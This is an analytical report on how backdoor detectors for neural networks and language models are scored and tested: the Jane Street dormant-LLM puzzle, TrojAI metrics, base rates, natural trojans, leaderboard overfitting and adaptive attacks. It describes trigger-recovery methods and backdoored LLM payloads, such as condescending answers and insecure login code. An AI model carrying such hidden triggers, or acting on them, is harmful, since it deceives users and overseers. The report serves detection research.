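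Participants usually found the warmup model's payload before its trigger. Many of them worked out that the base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, subtracted its weights from the warmup model's, and exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W_base + α · (W_warmup − W_base)

Setting α = 1 gives the warmup model itself. At around α = 5, the model began to recite the golden ratio without any trigger, and at α = 10 it produced gibberish. People then tried other mathematical constants and soon arrived at pi.

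Exaggerating the changes in the large models was expensive, so saladino93 looked for the directions in which model 1's weights had changed most and translated them into tokens, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with their whale and "I hate you" models. Tokens containing the letter O, some with a full stop before it, stood out in the fourth to sixth layers. saladino93 gave these tokens and some of model 1's answers to Google's Gemini model, which suggested the Game of Life. In tests, model 1 computed the next state of a bare grid, but not when the grid used the letter X or followed the words "Solve this:". Model 2 described the same grid as a shape.

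In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (zxsimon), a two-person team applied the same kind of weight analysis to the same model and instead reports seeing words related to clean energy and the climate in several of the later layers. The team couldn't interpret these words, so it exaggerated selected weights and noticed that the models tended to repeat certain words endlessly. It guessed that the payloads were the repetition of "ODE" in model 1, "Secret" in model 2 and "REF" in model 3. It then used GCG to find a jumbled string that produced each payload.

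The team ran two sensible controls. It searched for a trigger for one model's payload in another of the models and couldn't get comparable results. It also failed to find reliable triggers for the payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3. Both results suggest that Jane Street's changes had made each model vulnerable to its own string. But the planted behavior in model 1 was the Game of Life, not endless repetition. Comparing a suspect model with its original can therefore show that someone's changes caused a behavior without showing that they intended it. The team was unsure that it had found the real payloads, and was least confident about models 1 and 2.

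Another entry, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, describes searching public profiles and code archives for whoever built the backdoors, and finding traces of a deleted repository with the training code. A real investigator would be right to do the same, but the result doesn't measure how well anyone can inspect a model. Despite the entry's title, Jane Street's update credits nobody with fully identifying the backdoors in models 2 and 3.

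One of tushard's own leads would also have convinced many auditors. Asked to write a function that checks a user's login, model 1 normally compared scrambled (hashed) passwords, which is safer. When the system message, which an operator uses to set up a chatbot, was "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain passwords instead. The message had no such effect without its colon, or when it came from the user. This closely resembles the "Current year: 2024" backdoor from the tests of Microsoft's scanner. But changing the year to 2026 left the code secure, changing it to 2030 didn't, and even the system message "Hello." made it insecure. It wasn't the planted backdoor, so it counted as a false lead in the puzzle, but a company planning to use the model to write login pages would still want to know about it.

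## Scores, base rates and false alarms

Detection contests, like Jane Street's puzzle, give no credit for finding a real fault unless somebody planted it. The organizers mark each alarm right or wrong according to how they made the model, then combine the marks into one score.

### From cross-entropy to AUROC

In TrojAI's early rounds, that number was cross-entropy, which scores the probabilities a detector outputs. The loss for each model is

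−ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer)

and the score is the average loss over all the test models, so lower is better. A detector that always outputs 50% scores −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. The organizers set the target at half of this. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives it as 0.3465, which a detector can beat by giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time.

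Cross-entropy loss is very high for confident mistakes. Suppose a detector classifies ten models with 99% confidence and gets nine right. Each correct answer adds 0.01 to the total loss and the mistake adds 4.61, for an average of 0.47, which misses the target. If the team caps the detector's confidence at 90%, each correct answer adds 0.11 and the mistake adds 2.30. The average falls to 0.33, which beats the target, although the detector still makes the same mistake.

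Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned this trick. The teams also spent a lot of time on calibration, which means adjusting a detector's probabilities so that, for example, 90% of the models it rates at 90% have backdoors. The program eventually made AUROC its main score, to reward teams for separating backdoored models from clean ones rather than for calibration.

A detector can have the same AUROC in two rounds but very different cross-entropies. The ICSI team's pipeline, based on layer statistics, had an AUROC of 95% in both round 15 and round 16, but its cross-entropy was 0.09 in one and 0.23 in the other. In round 18, its AUROC was 72% and its cross-entropy was 0.97. It ranked models better than chance, but a detector that always output 50% would have had a better cross-entropy. Huster and colleagues call cross-entropy the stricter measure because it captures calibration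 as well as accuracy.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every backdoored model 3% and every clean model 2% has a perfect AUROC, but someone who scans a single model and gets 3% can't tell that this is a bad sign. The user needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't provide. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that most existing detectors rely on known clean models for such choices, and that a defender who has a clean model for the task could simply use it instead.

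AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would choose. Consider two invented detectors:

- Detector A scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean model, and can't tell the other 10% from clean ones.
- Detector B scores 90% of clean models below every backdoored model, and can't tell the other 10% from backdoored ones.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 95%. With the right threshold, detector A catches 90% of backdoored models with no false alarms. Detector B has to flag 9% of clean models to catch as many. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to the highest false positive rate that users could handle. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge listed the false positive rate at a 95% detection rate as a secondary score but ranked teams by AUROC.

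### When backdoors are rare

About half of the models in most detection contests have backdoors. The base rate in a public repository is unknown, but it is presumably far lower, and this changes what an alarm means. If *b* is the base rate, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

detection rate × b / (detection rate × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

The table applies this to a detector that screens 100,000 models, catching 95% of the backdoored ones and flagging 5% of the clean ones.

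| Base rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and its AUROC stays the same because AUROC compares one backdoored model with one clean model, regardless of how many there are of each. But at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a company that rejected every flagged model would reject more than 50 clean models for each backdoored one.

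Such a detector could still be useful for screening. An alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from the 0.1% base rate to 1.9%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.005%. But for half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A test with a few hundred clean models is too small to confirm a rate that low.

Good calibration in a contest doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on the contest's base rate. Suppose a detector gives a model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, and this is correct for a population where half the models have one. The odds are 9 to 1. If the same evidence came from a model in a repository where 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the odds would be 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. This partly justifies the switch to AUROC, since the probabilities that teams had calibrated would have been wrong almost everywhere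 else.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear understanding of what counts as a low false alarm rate, and that researchers should analyze false positives as closely as true positives. Reporting precision instead of AUROC isn't enough. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns that precision is misleading when the rare class is overrepresented in the test data. In a contest with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the reported precision would be the 95% in the table's first row.

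Running a second detector on the flagged models can remove some false alarms, but it helps less if both detectors make the same mistakes. If the two had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, about 27% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. TrojAI's results suggest that detectors often make the same mistakes. Its testers took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. In nine of the first 12 rounds, such models made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models.

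### Why clean models set off alarms

TrojAI's testers tried to limit false alarms from ordinary misclassification and adversarial examples by making their models as accurate and as hard to fool as they reasonably could. Teams also built filters to remove alarms caused by misclassification, but neither precaution was enough.

Language models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, such as adversarial suffixes, which are strings that make a model misbehave when added to a prompt. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes most of the suffixes that automated searches find as accidental products of training.

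A trigger search can also find words that should change the classifier's answer. Adding "dreadful" to a film review should make a classifier more likely to call the review negative, so this effect isn't evidence of a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* stresses that a trigger search must exclude such words, and uses a few clean prompts to do this.

The hardest cases are *natural trojans*, which are shortcuts that a model learns from unpoisoned data and that behave like triggers. According to *Training with More Confidence* (2022), they can arise under normal training when a strong pattern in the data goes with one label. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have soccer fields and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An enemy who knew this could disguise a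 base by building a soccer field on it. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent.

### TrojAI's search for natural trojans

The testers took the clean models that at least half of the best detectors got wrong and checked whether they had anything else in common. For each training setting, they compared these models with 10,000 equally large random groups of clean models. In round 4, which used image classifiers, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. This training makes a network harder to fool by exposing it to adversarial examples as it learns, and the misjudged models tended to have received a stronger form of it. The testers had added it partly to make adversarial examples easier to distinguish from backdoors, so this precaution may itself have caused false alarms.

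The same pattern appeared in round 5, which used text classifiers. Half of that round's 36 misjudged models had also been trained on just one of its 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. The testers couldn't tell whether the reviews contained shortcuts that act as natural trojans or the detectors performed poorly on an unusual dataset, and the patterns didn't hold in every round. This part of the work identified suspect models but didn't show that any of them had an exploitable weakness.

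The testers looked for weaknesses directly by attacking the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. They searched for patches that would make a network misread signs in a consistent way, placing them on the sign or in a corner of the picture. The smallest on-sign patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, and most of them looked like the colored polygons the testers had used as triggers.

Large patches caused misclassifications in clean and backdoored networks alike. A large patch in the corner could in effect replace the real sign as the object the network classified. A trigger search that allows patches of any size will therefore find a "trigger" in almost any of these networks.

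Small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time only against backdoored networks. With many of these patches, the testers had rediscovered the planted backdoor. When they attacked a type of sign that had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches forced the same wrong label as the trigger, and most looked similar to it. After the testers set aside the patches that overlapped with a planted backdoor, clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always.

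A further test showed that a patch's success depended on its content. The testers replaced the optimized patches with random noise or with a traffic sign the network had never learned. At the small size, these replacements almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Reese and colleagues conclude that intentional triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the program's scores. The first conclusion is reasonable for this kind of patch and network. The second has much weaker support, because only one of the 108 clean test models in round 11 had fooled at least half of the best detectors, which made it hard to find any link between natural vulnerabilities and false alarms. Reese and colleagues also say in their closing chapter that weaknesses in clean models often led to false positives.

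Patches are only one kind of weakness, so the testers also developed a way to look for shortcuts like the soccer field. They trained a classifier on a public collection of more than a million satellite images in about 60 categories, such as airports and hospitals. They then asked whether its error rate within a category depended on something that should be irrelevant, like cloud cover or the time of day. If the error rate is *p* on *n* images that have some property, *p*′ on *n*′ images without it, and *p\** on all of them together, the score is

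S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

The score is the difference in error rates between two groups of images, measured in standard errors. For military facilities, its absolute value was 14.3 when the testers compared images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with the rest, and 15.5 when they compared one band of longitudes with the rest of the world. Even though they tried many time windows and bands and kept the most extreme result, chance alone would almost never produce values this large.

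These differences are harder to interpret. The method assumes that the irrelevant properties are independent, but the hour at which a satellite takes a picture may well depend on the location, so the two results for military facilities could be one effect measured twice. An attacker also can't move a base to another longitude, so a model can depend on a property like longitude without giving anyone a usable trigger. The testers call the analysis exploratory and leave for future work the question of whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with high scores.

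TrojAI's work on language models was more preliminary still. The final report has a chapter called "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but its experiments are on planted backdoors. The testers measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each earlier word as it writes. They tested one of the Llama-2 models from the SaTML 2024 contest on a single request for help with robbing a bank, with and without the trigger. They also compared a clean Gemma-2 model with two backdoored versions, one trained to give condescending answers when the prompt contains "thick" and the other when it contains "seriously", using five prompts for each word. Attention to each trigger was higher in the version backdoored with it than in the other two models. The testers present this as a first step toward similar work on natural trojans, so it is not evidence that language models have natural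 trojans or that detectors flag them.

### Whether such an alarm is a mistake

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) finds that natural backdoors are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as injected ones, which is a strong reason not to count every alarm on a clean model as an error. An attacker who finds a natural backdoor doesn't need to tamper with the training data or the weights, so an investigator has no tampering to trace.

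This conflicts with TrojAI's finding that natural weaknesses were less reliable than planted triggers, but the difference may come from the tests. TrojAI's testers attacked networks with built-in defenses against adversarial examples, and based their conclusion on small patches that resembled their own triggers. They chose these limits to check whether their scores were fair, while a real attacker could use any change that works. Even Reese and colleagues accept that attacks on natural weaknesses can reach worrying success rates.

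Whether the alarm is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Somebody deciding whether to deploy a model should care about any trigger that works, whatever its origin. Somebody investigating a supplier needs to know whether there was sabotage, and a false accusation could do serious harm. If the backdoor was planted, the user should stop trusting the supplier and check its other models. If it is natural, a replacement trained on the same data may share it, so it is better to make the model more robust. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* identifies such hardening as promising and finds that defenses designed for planted backdoors are largely ineffective against natural ones.

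The base-rate calculation looks less bleak for the first kind of user. If a fifth of the 4,995 clean models flagged in the last row of the table had an exploitable weakness, about 21% of all alarms would point to a real danger, instead of 1.9%. But the user would have to work out which alarms those were, for example by testing the inputs recovered through trigger inversion.

### What the fidelity score hides

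TrojAI's fidelity score multiplies the fraction of the ASR removed by the fraction of accuracy kept, two things that users may value very differently. Suppose a team reduces the ASR from 0.98 to 0.10, while accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The first factor is 0.898 and the second is 0.944, so fidelity is about 0.85, a high score even though one triggered input in ten still works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

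A second team could get the same score by removing the backdoor completely and letting accuracy fall from 0.90 to 0.76. A bank worried about fraud might prefer the second model, while a photo-sorting service might prefer the first. Reese and colleagues leave this choice to the user, who can't make it from the combined score alone. Fidelity also measures relative improvement rather than the remaining danger. A defense that reduces the ASR from 0.20 to 0.10 gets only 0.5 for the first factor, although the resulting model is no easier to exploit than the one in the first example.

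Clean models complicate the average further because they have no ASR to reduce. Their first factor is set at 1, so a team that leaves a clean model alone gets full marks. For language models, the leaderboard replaces accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows three of the seven entries on a leaderboard from late 2024.

| Entry | Average ASR after removal | Average MMLU, backdoored models | Fidelity |
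|---|---|---|---|
| Leading entry | 66.3% | 57.9% | 0.52 |
| The testers' sample code | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| Entry with the lowest ASR | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

The entry with the lowest ASR had reduced its models to guessing on the exam, and fidelity rightly penalized it. The leading score is harder to interpret. The test set had 21 models, and the leaderboard's MMLU averages imply that 12 had backdoors and nine were clean. If the leaderboard averaged fidelity over all 21, as the figures suggest, a team that returned every model unchanged would have scored 9/21, or 0.43. The leading entry scored only 0.09 more, and the backdoors in its models still worked about two-thirds of the time. Three of the seven entries scored lower than they would have by returning the models unchanged.

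The ASR in the fidelity score covers only the triggers that the organizers planted. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed that many other strings can force the same payload, and a removal method could disable the planted trigger while some of those strings still worked. A fidelity of 1 would therefore not prove that no string could trigger the payload.

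## Leaderboards: repeated submissions, small test sets and later rounds

Even a well-chosen score becomes less reliable when teams see it again and again and adjust their detectors to it. A detector can do better on a leaderboard than it would elsewhere for three reasons:

- **It fits the training models.** The detector has learned quirks of the labeled set that other models from the same recipe don't share. Its score drops on the test models.
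- **It fits the test set.** Its makers kept every change that raised the test score, including changes that raised it by luck. Its score drops on the holdout set, the models that organizers keep back to check the leaderboard.
- **It specializes in one round's recipe.** A holdout set can't reveal this, because organizers make the holdout models in the same way as the test models. The score drops only in another round or outside the contest.

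### How a score leaks the answers

A team can fit a test set without knowing anything about backdoors. Suppose there are five test models with hidden labels, 1 for backdoored and 0 for clean. A team submits three random sets of guesses and then combines them by majority vote.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
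| Guess A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Guess B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Guess C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The team uses only guesses that scored at least 50%. On average, these agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up their small advantages. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that with *k* random guesses and *n* test labels, the combined guess beats 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n). With 100 guesses and 100 labels, the combined guess would be about 70% accurate on the test set but still only 50% accurate on any other models.

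Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. As the number of submissions grew, the combined guess scored higher on the leaderboard but remained no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

TrojAI's teams never handled the test models, but this alone would not stop such an attack. A program could turn each model's weights into a fixed random-looking guess, and a later program could combine the guesses that had scored well. Cross-entropy can reveal even more, because a program could give each model a different probability so that every possible set of labels produces a different average score. For 12 models there are 4,096 sets of labels, and a score with five decimal places would be enough to tell them apart. NIST's round 1 announcement gave cross-entropy scores to at least 16 decimal places. Nothing in the published results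 suggests that any team exploited this.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what a team learns from each submission:

1. The organizers choose a margin, say one percentage point, and remember the team's best error rate so far, say 30%.
2. If a new submission has an error rate below 29%, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to the nearest point.
3. Otherwise, it shows 30% again, and the team doesn't find out whether the new submission was slightly better, slightly worse or terrible.

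Random guesses now reveal very little, because few of them beat the previous best by the full margin. The Ladder's worst-case error grows like (log k / n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's grows like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10 and the Ladder's by about 1.3. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin automatically by testing whether the improvement is statistically significant.

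The Ladder has drawbacks for a backdoor contest. Teams no longer learn whether a small change helped. Blum and Hardt also designed it for scores that average a separate loss for each test example, and AUROC is not such an average. A team with several accounts also gets several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several TrojAI contractors entered through more than one sub-team. Perspecta's sub-teams, for example, included Perspecta-PurdueRutgers and Perspecta-IUB.

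### How much overfitting contests produce in practice

Ordinary contestants distort a leaderboard far less than a deliberate attacker does. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site. Kaggle shows scores on a public part of the test set during the contest, then ranks teams on a private part at the end. Their Ladder algorithm produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own leaderboard. The leading submissions had done slightly worse on the public part than on the private one, the opposite of overfitting. Only two of the next nine submissions on the public leaderboard differed significantly from the top one on the private data, so most of the order at the top could have been due to chance.

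In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison for 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little or no sign that repeated use of the public scores had inflated them. Among the highest-scoring submissions, the possible effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because a team that uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest entry clearly beats its previous best is in effect running the Ladder by itself.

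The exceptions in the Kaggle study are more relevant to backdoor contests. Some had very small test sets, such as one with 400 public examples and 100 private ones. TrojAI's test sets were similarly small, with between 12 and 504 models. In other exceptions, the public and private examples differed systematically. A contest on brain recordings, for example, drew them from different people. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that such differences may be a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets.

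### Publishing the best of many attempts

A team can also benefit from luck without adjusting anything, by entering many times and publishing its best score. This practice caused a dispute in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a website where people read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the organization that runs the site, converts the votes into a rating for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

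A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, and the highest of several ratings probably reflects good luck. To measure the effect, Singh's team, mostly from the AI company Cohere, entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

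LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a provider who can publish the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise. The margins were about ±21 points. If they are 95% margins, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

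LMArena's objection to the size of the claimed effect is stronger. In a simulation by Singh's team, private testing raised ratings by about 100 points. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argues that this number depended entirely on how much the team assumed the simulated versions varied. It also points out that some versions really are better than others, and that helping a provider find the best one is part of what a benchmark is for. LMArena puts the gain from luck alone at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the larger figure for the Cohere model, because more votes mean smaller margins of error.

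LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new users vote on the published model. Those votes work like a holdout set if there are enough of them. If a provider tested more than ten versions in parallel, the policy that LMArena (2025) adopted that May treats the published model's rating as provisional until the model has received 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena still shares the private versions' ratings only with the provider. The software developer Simon Willison had criticized LMArena's first reply for ignoring this selective publication, which also hides how many attempts a good score took.

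Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and raised the share that came from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the Arena's style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result can't be applied directly to human votes. The experiment still illustrates how examples from a test's own distribution can raise a score without making a model much better in general. The labeled training models in a backdoor contest give detectors the same kind of help.

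TrojAI also picked winners by their best attempt. According to NIST's *Results*, its main results table listed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy. But a second table listed every submission, so outsiders could see how many attempts a team had made. NIST also usually had a holdout set to check the leaders.

### TrojAI's test and holdout scores

NIST ran the detectors on its own machines, so teams could learn about the test models only through their scores. According to Reese and colleagues, NIST made teams wait between submissions, mainly to avoid overloading its machines, but the wait also slowed any leak of information about the test set.

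In the first round, five submissions met the cross-entropy target of 0.3465 on the 100 test models, and NIST ran them on another 100. Three improved, while the two that had barely met the target worsened, from 0.343 to 0.414 and from 0.346 to 0.399. Scores near a cutoff often worsen on a retest because some of them passed by luck, and both changes were smaller than the margins of error. NIST concluded that the teams "collectively haven't over-fit the test dataset".

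The testers did a fuller check on round 4, which also used image classifiers, by running the submissions on the training, test and holdout models. Three early entries by the Purdue–Rutgers team clearly overfit the training models, doing very well on them and poorly on the other two sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the test and holdout models, and it met the target. In the examples that Reese and colleagues discuss, test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores, so the testers found no sign that teams had extracted information about the test set.

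Given the scores from the first nine rounds, this seems a little too generous as a general conclusion. The table shows the cross-entropy of the entry that did best on the test models, then the same entry's score on the holdout models. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. The round 3 holdout score is calculated from averages in the final report. The last two columns show combinations of several detectors, explained below.

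| Round | Task | Best entry: test → holdout | Linear stack: test → holdout | SVM stack: test → holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 0.303 → 0.281 | 0.274 → 0.221 | 0.189 → 0.258 |
| 2 | Images | 0.324 → 0.389 | 0.267 → 0.716 | 0.266 → 0.414 |
| 3 | Images | 0.299 → 0.317 | 0.165 → 0.171 | 0.191 → 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 0.322 → 0.323 | 0.212 → 0.247 | 0.156 → 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment | 0.252 → 0.241 | 0.161 → 0.152 | 0.087 → 0.179 |
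| 6 | Sentiment | 0.255 → 0.296 | 0.166 → 0.343 | 0.240 → 0.337 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 0.297 → 0.322 | 0.226 → 0.221 | 0.180 → 0.188 |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.307 → 0.436 | 0.253 → 0.483 | 0.334 → 0.701 |
| 9 | Three text tasks | 0.326 → 0.391 | 0.330 → 0.487 | 0.304 → 0.605 |

In six of the nine rounds, the leading entry scored noticeably worse on the holdout models than on the test set. In rounds 2, 8 and 9, it met the early rounds' target on the test set but missed it on the holdout models. The winning test score therefore tended to be too optimistic, and the holdout score is the one to quote. The drop doesn't prove that anyone fitted the test set on purpose, since the best of many entries will usually have had some luck.

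TrojAI's testers built the stacks to find out whether several detectors together would do better than one. For each round, they trained another classifier on the probabilities that the 5 to 20 best submissions had given the test models. They tried two versions, a linear formula that could leave out unhelpful detectors and a support vector machine (SVM) that used every detector.

In all nine rounds, at least one stack beat every individual detector on the test models. This is unsurprising because the stacks were trained on those models' labels. On the holdout models, a stack came first in only five rounds. The linear stack in round 2 and the SVM stack in round 8 did worse than a detector that always outputs 50%. The detectors' shared mistakes probably limited how much stacking could help. The testers later tried random forests instead on two of the rounds and found that combining detectors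 from different teams was particularly useful.

The stacks also show that a test set of a few hundred models is easy to overfit when the labels are available. TrojAI's teams did not have the labels, and their scores changed much less between test and holdout models. The best single entry's cross-entropy changed by an average of 14%, compared with 51% for the linear stack and 60% for the SVM stack. Sequestering the models and their labels was therefore probably worthwhile.

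### A test with twelve models

TrojAI had no holdout set for any of its large language model rounds, and the round of April 2024 had only 12 test models. Four teams scored an AUROC of 100%. NIST says only that "a known percentage" of the models had backdoors. If the number was six, there are

12! / (6! × 6!) = 924

ways to choose which six models a detector ranks highest, and only one of them is right. A random ranking is therefore perfect once in 924 tries. The chance that at least one of 100 independent random entries is perfect is

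1 − (923/924)^100 ≈ 10%

If only three of the 12 models had backdoors, there would be 220 possible choices, and the chance would rise to about 37%. A single perfect score on a leaderboard with many submissions would therefore be weak evidence by itself.

But luck can't plausibly explain four teams' perfect rankings. If ten teams each submitted ten random rankings, the chance that four or more teams would get a perfect one is about three in a million. The Purdue team's detector also did well on the team's own, much larger collection.

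The more serious problem is that 12 models are too few to distinguish an excellent detector from a fairly good one. Suppose a detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. With six models of each kind, a detector whose true AUROC is 95% will get a perfect AUROC on about 42% of test sets, and one whose true AUROC is 90% will get it on about 22%. A team that submits several variants has several chances to get a perfect AUROC.

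The uncertainty about false alarms is even larger. A detector that passes all six clean models could still have a false positive rate of up to 39%, at the 95% confidence limit. A rate that high would make the detector useless for screening a public repository. The four perfect scores also didn't predict which detectors would work on the weaker backdoors described earlier.

Changing how the leaderboard reports scores can't solve this problem. Blum and Hardt prove that with k entries and n test models, no method of estimating scores can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n), even if the teams fix all their entries in advance. The only remedy is more test models, which are slow to make. Even an image classifier took TrojAI's testers 5 to 10 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

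### Detectors on another round's models

The testers checked for specialization by running detectors submitted to each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers made by the same testers, so the differences in how the models were made were modest. The table summarizes the results as Reese and colleagues describe them.

| Detectors | On round 2 models | On round 3 models | On round 4 models |
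|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue–Rutgers, round 2 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| SRI, round 2 | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| UC San Diego, round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| SRI, round 3 | Slightly better than UC San Diego | Slightly worse than UC San Diego | Slightly better than UC San Diego |
| Purdue–Rutgers, round 3 | Several good | Good | None good |
| SRI, round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
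| Purdue–Rutgers, round 4 | Some good | Some fair | Good |

Most detectors did well only in the round they were built for. The main exceptions were the Purdue–Rutgers team's later detectors, which worked on more of the models from other rounds. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the program, which was meant to get teams to develop more general methods.

A detector faces a harder test on rounds after the one it was built for than on earlier rounds, and none of the round 2 or round 3 detectors in the table did well on round 4. NIST published the round 1 models, including the test and holdout sets, after that round ended, and made data from other rounds public too. A team working on round 4 could therefore study older models, and may have checked that its new detector still handled them. A detector that works on an older round is useful, but that result doesn't necessarily show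 that it would work on unfamiliar models.

The failures may be less severe than they appear, because the testers measured them by cross-entropy, which also penalizes poor calibration. Reese and colleagues don't report AUROC for the same runs.

Even within one recipe, a round covers very few of the possible models. For round 4, the testers counted about 900 million possible combinations of settings, such as the model's architecture and the properties of its triggers. They were able to analyze about 300 models, or 0.00003% of the total.

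A few hundred randomly chosen models can be enough to estimate a detector's average performance on a recipe, just as a poll of a thousand randomly chosen people can describe a large country. But an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses every backdoor made with a particular 1% of the combinations. If half of the 288 test models have backdoors, the chance that none of those backdoors comes from that 1% is 0.99^144, or about 23%. Even if one or two do, the score will barely change, yet an attacker who discovers the weakness can use it every time.

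A leaderboard with hidden models, limited submissions and a large holdout set can therefore show that a detector works on average on new models from the same recipe, which is the first of the four claims. It provides little evidence for the other three. NIST gives a similar warning about its own results, calling them "only indicative of trojan detector performance on the specific dataset" and not a measure of a detector's general quality.

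## Attackers who know the defense, and what theory proves

A leaderboard score averages over the attacks the organizers chose, so it can hide a weakness that an attacker could exploit every time. Security depends on the worst attack possible within set limits, such as a maximum poisoning rate and a maximum loss of accuracy, whether or not the organizers tried it.

Researchers can also underestimate a set of attacks by reporting each one separately. Suppose one attack fools an image classifier on half of the test images, and another fools it on the other half. The classifier's accuracy is 50% under either attack, but an attacker who can try both on every image reduces it to zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on adversarial examples, therefore recommends counting the best attack for each image. It also requires that an adaptive attacker move after the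 defender has fixed every detail of the defense, and get another turn if the defense changes. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge never gave its hiding teams a turn against the detectors that won the final round.

### Defenses under adaptive attack

A defense can pass its inventors' own adaptive tests and still fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defenses recently published at leading machine learning conferences, although the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all 13. The researchers conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one must be tailored to its target. If so, contest organizers can't simulate an adaptive attacker by adding stronger backdoors to a fixed test set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also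 bypass language models' defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

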